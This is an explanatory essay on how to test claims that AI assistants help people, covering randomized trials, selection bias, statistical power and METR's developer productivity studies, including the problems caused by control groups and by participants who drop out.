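# How much human-subject evidence should back claims that an AI assistant helps

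## What a claim that an assistant helps says, and how it is tested

An AI assistant is software that people use while they write, program, look things up or make decisions. Most assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. The companies that sell assistants say their products save time. Hospitals hope assistants will make diagnoses more accurate, and some safety researchers hope they will help people catch other AI systems' mistakes.

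All of these are claims about people, so testing one means observing people at work, some with the assistant and some without it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such research a human uplift study, meaning a randomized controlled trial, or something close to one, that measures how access to AI changes human performance. In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets the assistant. Paskov and colleagues admit that "uplift" is a bit of a misnomer, because people can perform worse with AI.

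How much human-subject evidence a buyer, a hospital or a regulator should want depends on how serious a mistake would be. But nobody can test the claim "it helps" as it stands.

### The five parts of a testable claim

A testable claim that an assistant helps specifies the people, the tasks, the comparison, the outcome and the period. Changing any of these may change the answer. An assistant might help trainees a lot without helping veterans, and one that is good for drafting letters may be useless for checking contracts. The benefit can be large compared with working without any tool but small compared with using a search engine. People who finish sooner may have done worse work, or may be faster only while the assistant is new to them.

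*Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) is a ruling by the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog. It covers claims Microsoft made on its website about Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and its other office programs. One implied claim under review was "Copilot makes it faster to get your work done." That claim doesn't specify who works faster, at which tasks, or compared with what.

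Microsoft based one of its productivity claims on a survey of 885 people who used Copilot at work. They rated their agreement with statements about its benefits on a five-point scale. Among the newest users, with three to six weeks' experience, 67% said they were more productive, compared with 75% of those with more than ten weeks. The National Advertising Division accepted this as evidence that users perceive a gain, but not that the gain is objective, noting that people know what Copilot is for and may answer accordingly. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing but agreed to follow the recommendations. The decision is arguably harsh, since the advertisement did report what users "say". But the survey had no comparison group, and even the rise from 67% to 75% is ambiguous. It could come from practice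 or from disappointed users having given up Copilot before the survey.

One testable version of the claim specifies the people, task, comparison, outcome and period: *in the fourth to sixth month after getting Copilot, office workers at large firms spend fewer hours a week on email than similar colleagues who have the same software without it.*

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month experiment on 7,137 workers in 66 firms, which randomly assigned access to the tool. In the second half of the experiment, workers who had the tool and used it spent two fewer hours on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers did not detect any change in the quantity or mix of tasks people did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that using the tool reduces time spent on email, which is much narrower than "faster to get your work done". A claim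 that people achieved more, or did better work, would need its own test.

### The time nobody sees

Suppose Gail writes a report in 52 minutes with an assistant. Whether the assistant helped her depends on the counterfactual, which is the unobserved time she would have taken to write the same report that same afternoon without it.

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the standard notation for causal effects. Each person *u* has two potential outcomes: Y<sub>t</sub>(*u*) with the treatment and Y<sub>c</sub>(*u*) under the control condition, meaning whatever the comparison group uses instead. The effect on that person is the difference, Y<sub>t</sub>(*u*) − Y<sub>c</sub>(*u*), so an effect is always relative to some alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. Holland calls this the fundamental problem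 of causal inference.

Timing Gail twice, once with the assistant and once without, would not isolate the assistant's effect, because having written the report once, she will be quicker the second time whatever tools she has. Before-and-after comparisons do work for some things. Holland's example is a light switch. If you flick it and the lamp comes on, you can be fairly sure the lamp would otherwise have stayed off, because nothing else in the room changed.

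With four imaginary workers it is possible to cheat and write down both times for everyone.

| Worker | Minutes without assistant | Minutes with assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Omar | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Gail | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Pete | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Average | 50 | 47 | −3 |

The assistant slows the two fast workers a little and speeds up the two slow ones. The average treatment effect is −3 minutes, a saving of 3 minutes per report. This average also equals the difference between the two column averages, 47 − 50, and Holland uses that fact to get around the fundamental problem. Researchers can estimate one column from some people and the other from different people, so they never need both numbers for the same person.

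Who gets the assistant matters a great deal, though. Suppose the employer offers it to anyone who wants it, and Ruth and Omar, who are quick and like gadgets, volunteer. The employer then compares their times with the assistant (34 and 42 minutes, average 38) to Gail and Pete's times without it (60 and 70, average 65). The assistant slowed both volunteers, by 3 minutes on average, but they were already 30 minutes faster than Gail and Pete, so it appears to save 27 minutes (30 − 3). This error is called selection bias.

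Workplace wellness programs, which employers run to improve staff health and cut medical bills, show how comparing people who join a program with those who don't can mislead. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* covers two randomized studies in which 35% and 56% of eligible employees took part. In one of them, in Illinois, the people who joined had already spent less on medical care and gone to the gym more often the year before. Comparing joiners with non-joiners would therefore credit the program with differences that existed before it began. When the researchers instead compared randomly assigned groups, among nearly 5,000 employees, they found no significant effect on medical spending after more than two years. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, expect the same problem with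 AI because early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated than other people.

Randomization fixes this by taking the choice away from the workers. Suppose the employer draws two of the four names from a hat and gives those two workers the assistant. There are six possible pairs, and the differences the employer would see are −27, −12, −3, −3, +6 and +21 minutes. Their average is −3, the true effect, so on average the method favors neither fast workers nor slow ones.

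But the results of the six draws vary widely. One draw picks Ruth and Omar again and gives the same absurd 27 minutes, and another makes the assistant look very harmful. Randomization removes the systematic error but leaves chance error, which shrinks as the number of workers grows. Most of the statistical vocabulary describes how much chance error is left.

### The statistical vocabulary

A study needs to state its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. In the email result, the saving of two hours a week is the average among people who used the tool, about 80% of those who got it. If the other 20% saved nothing, the average saving across everyone with access is 0.8 × 2, or about 1.6 hours a week. The 1.6-hour figure is the relevant one for a firm deciding whether to buy licenses for all its staff, and the 2-hour figure is the relevant one for a worker who intends to use the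 tool. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report both.

In a trial where 100 workers write a report with the assistant and 100 write one without it, the assistant group might be 3 minutes faster on average. Those 3 minutes are the effect size in natural units. Researchers also divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual times vary, to get Cohen's *d*. If the standard deviation is 15 minutes, *d* is 3/15 = 0.2.

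The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the assistant made no difference. Here it is about 0.16. People often misread it as the probability that the assistant makes no difference. Researchers usually declare an effect when the p-value is below a threshold they fixed beforehand. This threshold, called the false-positive rate or alpha, is the chance of declaring an effect when there is none. It is usually 5%, so this trial would not count as a success.

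The assistant may still save time, but the result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 7 minutes saved to about 1 minute lost. A 7-minute saving might be well worth paying for.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true saving is 3 minutes, a trial like this one has a power of about 29%. With 200 people, the measured saving has to exceed 4 minutes to pass the 5% threshold, so any trial that detected the saving would overestimate it.

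Kelly and colleagues want a stricter alpha of 0.5% for new claims about AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. But in this example, the stricter threshold cuts power from 29% to about 8% unless the researchers recruit many more workers.

### Four ways a study can mislead

In research, validity is how well a study supports a conclusion drawn from it. Kelly and colleagues take four kinds of validity from a standard textbook on experiments by Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

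A study has construct validity if its measure captures what people think it captures. If researchers measure only word count, they can't conclude that an assistant improves "writing quality". Internal validity concerns whether the assistant caused the difference between groups. If one group gets an assistant and a structured way of working while the other gets neither, the structure may have caused all of the improvement.

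External validity is whether a result holds for other people, places and versions of the software. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the Copilot experiment, most firms did not enter their highest-priority workers, because each participant had only a 50% chance of getting a license. The results may therefore not hold for the workers to whom firms would most like to give licenses.

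Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the claimed effect. If researchers test 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups, they run 48 tests, and at an alpha of 5% they should expect two or three "effects" from an assistant that does nothing. Preregistration, a dated public plan made before anyone sees the data, makes it harder to report only those results.

A bigger sample reduces only statistical error. If the measure is bad, a trial with 50,000 people gives a very precise estimate of the wrong thing. Paskov and colleagues leave statistical conclusion validity out of their scheme because the 16 practitioners they interviewed mostly described trouble with defining effects, establishing causes and generalizing. This probably reflects what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't show that the statistics are sound. The median study they discussed had 110 participants. Split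 evenly into two groups, that gives only about a 55% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual alpha.

### The evidence people offer

Six kinds of evidence turn up in arguments about whether assistants help.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | How well the AI does alone on a fixed set of problems | Whether people do better when they use it |
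| Users' ratings | How much people like the assistant or its answers | Whether the answers they like improve their work |
| Self-reported gains | How much faster or better people think they have become | Whether they are right |
| Laboratory experiments | Performance on set tasks under controlled conditions | Whether the gain survives ordinary work, with its interruptions and deadlines |
| Field trials | Behavior in real workplaces, often over months | Whether a change in behavior leads to the results people want |
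| Trials with final outcomes | Those results themselves, such as patients' recovery | Whether the same would happen elsewhere, or with the next model |

The evidence lower in the table is generally closer to what a decision-maker wants to know, but it isn't always better. Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and control: in long, realistic studies, people without the assistant have more chances to get hold of AI anyway or to learn techniques from colleagues who have it. A careful laboratory experiment can therefore give better evidence than a field trial in which this happens.

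Field trials can also fail to measure quality. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* explains that, to protect privacy, the researchers in the Copilot experiment did not see what workers wrote. They therefore know that workers spent less time on email, but not whether the emails got better or worse. Final outcomes would answer questions like that but can take years to arrive, so researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, such as the quality of a doctor's notes instead of the patient's recovery.

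Benchmarks alone are poor predictors of effects on real work. They remain popular partly because anyone can rerun one when a new model comes out, whereas a human study needs a new group of participants. Needing new participants is a serious handicap because each human study estimates the effect of one model on one group of people doing one kind of task at one time. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that safety decisions usually depend instead on how well people will do with a model a few years after its launch, when they have become much better at using AI.

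## The comparison group: what people use instead, what they expect and who drops out

In the Copilot experiment, the comparison group kept their usual office software and lacked only the assistant, so the saving of two hours a week is relative to using that software without it. If the researchers had given the comparison group some other AI tool, the saving would probably have been smaller, and it would have measured Copilot's advantage over that tool.

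### Four comparisons, four answers

Suppose people take 50 minutes on average to write a report with a new assistant. The time it saves depends on what the control group uses instead.

| Control group uses | Average time | Saving with the new assistant | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word processor only | 80 min | 30 min | How much can the assistant do at all? |
| Web search | 65 min | 15 min | Should an office without AI get it? |
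| Last year's assistant | 54 min | 4 min | Is the upgrade worth paying for? |
| An experienced colleague's help | 45 min | −5 min | Can the assistant stand in for the colleague? |

All four figures are correct, but a seller would prefer the top row. The relevant row for a buyer is the one for what they would otherwise use, which for most offices is not a bare word processor. The bottom row also leaves out the colleague's time. If the colleague spends 20 minutes helping, the report takes 65 minutes of people's time, 15 minutes more than with the assistant.

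"Without AI" doesn't mean the same thing in every study. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about control conditions ranging from basic web search to access to human experts. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, and that some technology once called AI no longer goes by that name.

The time saved compared with a control group that works as usual also changes from year to year, because people's usual tools change. Suppose everyone in the control group uses web search at first, and the new assistant saves 15 minutes. If 60% of the control group uses last year's assistant a year later, the group's average time falls to 0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 65, or about 58 minutes. The new assistant then saves only about 8 minutes, though it hasn't changed.

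Researchers can keep the old comparison by forbidding AI in the control group, but they are then comparing the assistant with an increasingly uncommon way of working. Updating the control group each time can hide a large cumulative gain, a problem one of the practitioners likened to boiling a frog. If each of five new models cuts task time by 10% compared with the one before, each study shows only that 10% reduction, although the total is 41%. Reporting both comparisons helps where possible, but the one without AI requires people who are willing to work without it, and they are getting hard to find.

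### A trial in which AI slowed people down

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials of AI tools on experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the one from early 2025. Its 16 participants all contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

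The developers listed real work they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the control tasks, they could not use generative AI but could still use search engines, some of which use AI internally.

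The study randomized tasks instead of people, so every developer worked under both conditions and the fast developers could not end up mostly on one side by chance. The developers also defined their tasks before the random assignment, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more tasks.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut them by 20%. Across 246 tasks, they actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (METR's 95% confidence interval is +2% to +39%). Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%. The gap between the developers' impressions and the measured times is a strong reason to be cautious about self-reported gains.

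The estimate comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the data:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change in time is *e*<sup>β</sup> − 1, which here is 19%. The forecast adjusts for difficulty. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and without the adjustment the difference was 34%.

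Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors have. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to separate so many causes.

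Dropout was less of a problem in this control group than it was later. Developers left 7 control tasks and 6 AI tasks unfinished. Among developers who left none unfinished, the slowdown was 21%, so dropout doesn't seem to explain the result. During recruitment, nobody said they were declining because they disliked working without AI, but one developer said afterwards that this would probably keep them out of future trials.

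### The developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began another trial with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. They collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the earlier trial. They again randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI.

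| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 min |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 min |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 min |

The minus signs mean that tasks took *less* time with AI. METR calls these results a "speedup of -18%" and a "speedup of -4%", which is easy to misread because a negative speedup sounds like a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the returning developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged", apparently for this reason. The estimate had changed from 19% slower to 18% faster.

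Other people made the opposite mistake of claiming that METR had now proved an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects them. The 18% figure covers ten people, and its confidence interval runs from a large saving to a 9% slowdown. METR also thinks the data are biased.

The main problem was that more developers than before declined to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, leaving them out makes the trial underestimate the saving.

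Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI, and AI would cut that time by 10% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. AI would save 24% of the total time across all ten. If the developer submits only the eight, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10%.

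METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. People therefore gave up less money by refusing, which probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because nobody can tell how much of the extra refusal came from attachment to AI and how much from the lower pay.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This probably biases the estimate against AI again. If developers abandon the tasks that are most tedious by hand, the easier ones remain in the control group, and the average time without AI comes out too low. If they abandoned tasks at random, the study would lose data but the estimate would not be biased.

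Parallel work is harder to judge. Developers had begun using agents, AI systems that carry out a task on their own, and many did something unrelated while an agent worked. AI looks slower than it is if a developer counts the whole wait as time spent on the task, and faster than it is if they count only the minutes spent on instructions and forget some of the checking. METR considers these times unreliable but doesn't say which way the error goes, and it may not always go the same way.

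METR concludes that AI probably did speed up these developers and that its estimates are likely a lower bound. This is reasonable, but it addresses only bias, not chance error, and both intervals still include the possibility of no effect. The conclusion also assumes that developers know where AI helps them, which is harder to defend after the early-2025 trial. But people can be far too optimistic on average and still be right about which tasks will benefit more than others.

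A reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) gives some support for this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and leaned toward ones that gave a bigger gap, so the gap is probably exaggerated.

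TFD also estimated a 25% speedup for the developer who gained most, and calculated that the overall speedup would be about 20% if half the tasks and half the developers were missing. This calculation assumes that the missing developers all resembled the one who gained most, and TFD does not offer it as a best guess. It does suggest that missing people and tasks could make a fairly large effect look like a 6% one. No reanalysis can establish that they did, because METR doesn't have the data needed to check.

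### Other ways to make the comparison

METR proposed six alternatives, each with drawbacks. One is to run shorter, more intense experiments with better pay, which should reduce refusal because someone who won't give up AI for months might do so for a day. These experiments would be expensive, and a day is too short to see how people's work changes.

Giving every developer the same task prevents them from holding back the tasks where AI is most useful. It also removes their familiarity with the code, which seemed to matter so much in early 2025. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would also solve the problem of withheld tasks. But more developers would refuse to take part, because anyone who signed up would risk losing AI completely. The study would also need more people, because developers differ in speed and would no longer be compared with themselves.

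The remaining proposals avoid asking anyone to give up AI. METR could observe how developers use it, question them more carefully, or test how much AI agents can do alone. With observation, researchers would still have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Questionnaires would have to become much more accurate. In early 2025, developers estimated that AI had cut their completion time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, an error of 39 percentage points. Tests of agents working alone are useful for other purposes, but they can't show whether AI improves people's performance because no people take part.

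METR has tried several of its own alternatives. A week before it published the proposals, it released a study in which one of its researchers examined 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. METR said it wanted to put an upper bound on the productivity gain. A transcript records what the agent did, but someone still has to estimate how long the person would have taken without the agent, and whether they would have done the job at all.

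METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a much larger observational study. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

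The comparison group is Anthropic's own past. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, but many other things also changed at the company and could explain it. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The newest result comes from a randomized pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same program for training an AI model, and were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR describes this as a 1.8× speedup (8 / 4.4), equivalent to a 45% cut in time.

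This design avoids the refusal problem because nobody has to work without AI, but it only measures the advantage of one model over another. Multiplying the 1.8 by the earlier 18% saving would not give a valid total, because the tasks, the people and the older tools were all different. To get a total, METR would need to find people willing to do this same task without AI and measure how long they take.

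### Participants know which group they are in

In many drug trials, the control group takes a pill that looks like the real one but contains no drug. Patients don't know which pill they have, so their hopes affect both groups alike. This is called blinding, and it is seldom possible with an AI assistant because people know when they are talking to a chatbot. A fake chatbot that gave useless answers would fool hardly anyone and would waste the control group's time.

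The measured difference may therefore include an expectancy effect, a change caused by what people believe about the assistant. People who believe in it might try harder, or trust answers they should have checked. Several developers in METR's early-2025 trial said being in an experiment had led them to use AI more than was productive. Beliefs can affect the control group too. In late 2025 one developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

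To isolate the effect of expectations, researchers need a tool whose AI features they can fake convincingly, such as a computer mouse. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 students used the same ordinary mouse under three descriptions. One description was plain. For another, the researchers told students that "predictive AI" would steady the cursor and speed up long movements, and staged a small setup error to make this believable. For the third, students rested a hand on a sensor that supposedly let AI adapt the mouse to their heart rate and sweat, but the sensor measured nothing. Each student worked under all three descriptions, in random order, and made 675 clicks in total.

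The task was to click on targets of various sizes at various distances. According to Fitts' law, a well-tested rule from 1954, the time this takes increases linearly with an index of difficulty, log<sub>2</sub>(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target 16 cm away and 2 cm wide has a difficulty of log<sub>2</sub>(16), or 4 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 4 / 0.8 = 5 bits per second, a score that combines speed with accuracy.

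| Average result | Plain mouse | Sham "predictive AI" | Sham "biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Wrong clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Perceived usability (0–100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

Expectations rose by about two points on the seven-point scale. Throughput, errors, workload and usability did not change significantly. The drop in usability with the sham sensor was significant in one statistical test, but the data did not meet that test's assumptions, and a more suitable test gave a p-value of 0.10. No participant suspected a trick, and in interviews most still said they had noticed some help from the AI. Several called the mouse smoother or faster.

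This is good evidence that an AI label can raise people's expectations without making them better at using a mouse, but we can't extend it to chatbots with much confidence. von Felten and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed small ones. Earlier sham-AI experiments gave mixed results, with some finding faster reactions. Students have also used a mouse for years, so trying harder may not make them much quicker. Someone working with a chatbot has far more decisions to make, such as how long to persist and whether to check an answer, and beliefs could affect all of them.

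It is less clear whether researchers should want to remove expectations at all. Workers who get an assistant on the job also know they have it, and a firm that buys licenses gets its workers' enthusiasm along with the software. On this view, blinding would remove part of the effect the firm is paying for. Paskov and colleagues treat the choice as dependent on the claim. Expectations distort a study meant to measure what the model can do, or one that compares results across groups with different beliefs, but they may belong in an estimate of what will happen when people use the model.

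The argument is persuasive for the group with the assistant, provided that they are about as hopeful as ordinary users will be. It is weaker for the control group. People who have just been randomly assigned to work without a tool they love may sulk or rush, which wouldn't happen in an office that never had the tool. A trial can therefore overstate the assistant's benefit even when the enthusiasm of the group using it is realistic.

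When participants know which group they are in, researchers can partly compensate by asking them beforehand how much they expect to gain and by having the work graded by judges who don't know which group produced it. Blind grading doesn't change how participants behave, however. Blinding the participants themselves is more practical when a study compares two models, because a model's name is easier to hide than the fact that someone has a chatbot.

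### When the control group uses AI anyway

Someone in the control group of an AI study can often open a chatbot in another browser tab, whereas a patient in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug at a pharmacy. When people in the control group use a chatbot, this is called contamination, and it usually makes the assistant's effect look smaller than it is.

In the simplest case, the measured difference is the true effect multiplied by the difference in usage rates between the groups. If an assistant saves 10 minutes, and 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use it, the measured saving will be 0.6 × 10, or 6 minutes. Paskov and colleagues distinguish this use by the control group from spillover, where people in the control group don't use the assistant but pick up ideas from colleagues who do. In METR's design, spillover can happen within one person, since a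 developer can learn something from AI on Monday and use it on a control task on Tuesday.

Becker and colleagues checked screen recordings for contamination and found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of control tasks, or about 6%. At least one instance looked accidental. This is too little to explain the slowdown. If AI made no difference overall, each use in a control task would have had to save nearly three times the length of an average task to produce a 19% gap.

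Practitioners suggested several ways to keep a control group from using AI. Researchers can lend people restricted laptops, block AI sites on the network, recruit people who don't know each other, or schedule the groups at different times. Incentives to follow the rules may work better than surveillance alone, and an amnesty after the study lets participants admit to using AI without losing their pay. Blocking is probably the most effective method for a short laboratory task, but it has almost no chance of working over months of ordinary work, since most people also own a phone.

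Removing rule-breakers from the data, as some researchers do, is risky because the people who cheat may well be those who were struggling without AI. Removing them leaves an unusually capable control group, which makes the assistant look worse than it should. It is safer to keep everyone in their randomly assigned group and use the recordings or the amnesty answers to estimate how much contamination has shrunk the effect.

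A phased rollout avoids some of these difficulties. Companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once, and if they choose at random who gets it first, the people still waiting form the control group. Waiting a few months is easier to accept than giving up a tool one already uses, so fewer people should refuse to take part or resent having to wait. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the tool, and the method only works if people can't easily get the tool elsewhere.

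## How many participants a study needs

A study with a fair comparison group can still be too small to detect a real effect. The imaginary trial in which 200 workers wrote reports had only about a 29% chance of detecting a real saving of 3 minutes. Researchers can use a power analysis to calculate beforehand how many people would give them a better chance.

### The basic formula

If each of two groups has *n* people and individual times have a standard deviation of σ minutes, the difference between the group averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of σ√(2/*n*). With σ = 15 and 100 people per group, that is 2.1 minutes. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people because of the square root.

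At the usual alpha of 5%, a measured difference counts as an effect only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all trials would fall below the threshold by chance. For 80% of trials to reach it, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives the same figure for 80% power.

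Dividing the true effect by σ turns it into Cohen's *d*, so the condition becomes:

*d* = (z<sub>alpha</sub> + z<sub>power</sub>) × √(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the standard formula:

*n* per group = 2(z<sub>alpha</sub> + z<sub>power</sub>)² / *d*²

Here z<sub>alpha</sub> is 1.96 and z<sub>power</sub> is 0.84, so the top of the fraction is about 15.7. For the 3-minute saving, *d* is 0.2, so the study needs 15.7 / 0.04, or 393 people per group, compared with 100 in the imaginary trial.

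| True effect (*d*) | People per group, alpha 5% | People per group, alpha 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 666 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 42 |

These numbers are about one person per group too low because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from their data. The t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages, corrects for this. For example, Lakens (2014) gives 64 people per group for an effect of 0.5. At that effect size, raising the power from 80% to 99% to reduce the risk of missing a real effect requires 148 per group. Lowering alpha to 0.1% instead, to reduce the risk of a false positive, requires a similar number, 140.

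Lowering alpha from 5% to 0.5% raises z<sub>alpha</sub> from 1.96 to 2.81, which increases the required sample by about 70% whatever the effect size. Kelly and colleagues, who favor this stricter alpha, suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when nobody has a better estimate. At 80% power, a study would then need 334 to 592 participants, three to five times as many as in the median study that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed.

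Problems with the comparison group also increase the number of participants needed. In the earlier contamination example, a 10-minute saving shrank to 6 minutes because the control group used AI. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting a 6-minute saving takes about 2.8 times as many people as detecting a 10-minute saving.

Many outcomes are yes-or-no, such as whether a diagnosis is correct. For success rates of p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> in the two groups, the formula becomes:

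*n* per group = (z<sub>alpha</sub> + z<sub>power</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% takes 385 people per group. A rise from 5% to 10% takes 432, even though the rate doubles, and a rise from 5% to 6% takes more than 8,000. Studies of rare outcomes need many participants because most of them have the same result.

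### What twelve people can show

The most common sample size at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, is 12. A study that splits 12 people into two groups of six has 80% power only for effects of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. (The simple formula gives 1.6, but it omits the t-test correction, which matters a lot in samples this small.) In the report-writing example, an effect of 1.8 standard deviations means saving 27 minutes on a report that takes about 50, and few assistants help that much.

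The same 12 people can give a more precise estimate if each of them works both with and without the assistant. This within-subjects design removes the steady differences between fast and slow workers, so the chance error depends on how much the time saved varies from person to person. If *r* is the correlation between a person's times under the two conditions, the standard deviation of the time saved is σ√(2(1 − *r*)).

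With a correlation of 0.5 and σ = 15, that standard deviation is 15 minutes. A study of twelve people then has 80% power to detect an average saving of about 0.89 standard deviations, or 13 minutes. If the correlation is 0.8, the detectable saving falls to about 8 minutes, which is much better than 27 minutes but still far from 3. Detecting a 3-minute saving with this design would take 197 people at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 786 in two separate groups.

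Because practice makes people faster, each person needs two different reports of similar difficulty, and researchers have to randomize both the order and which report goes with the assistant.

Studies with 12 participants are still useful for finding usability problems, such as an undo button that people can't find. But a nonsignificant time difference from such a study is very weak evidence about whether the assistant saves time, and a significant difference has a separate problem.

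### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose an assistant truly saves 3 minutes and many research teams test it. Their estimates will scatter around 3 minutes, more widely in smaller trials. Only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors from zero pass the significance test. In a small trial that threshold is far above 3 minutes, so an estimate can pass only if chance has inflated it.

| People per group | Power | Smallest saving that passes the test | Average size of a significant result |
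|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 9.3 min | 11.5 min |
| 100 | 29% | 4.2 min | 5.5 min |
| 393 | 80% | 2.1 min | 3.4 min |

With 20 people per group, a significant result overstates the saving almost fourfold on average. About one in 20 significant results wrongly suggests that the assistant slows people down. Even if nobody cheats, readers will think the assistant saves 11 or 12 minutes if journals and marketing departments ignore the nonsignificant trials.

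Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. They find that overstatement becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and that estimates in the wrong direction become common below about 10%.

A large sample doesn't necessarily prevent this if the real effect is small. One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a 2007 paper based on a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. The difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant, but earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would exaggerate it about eightfold and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

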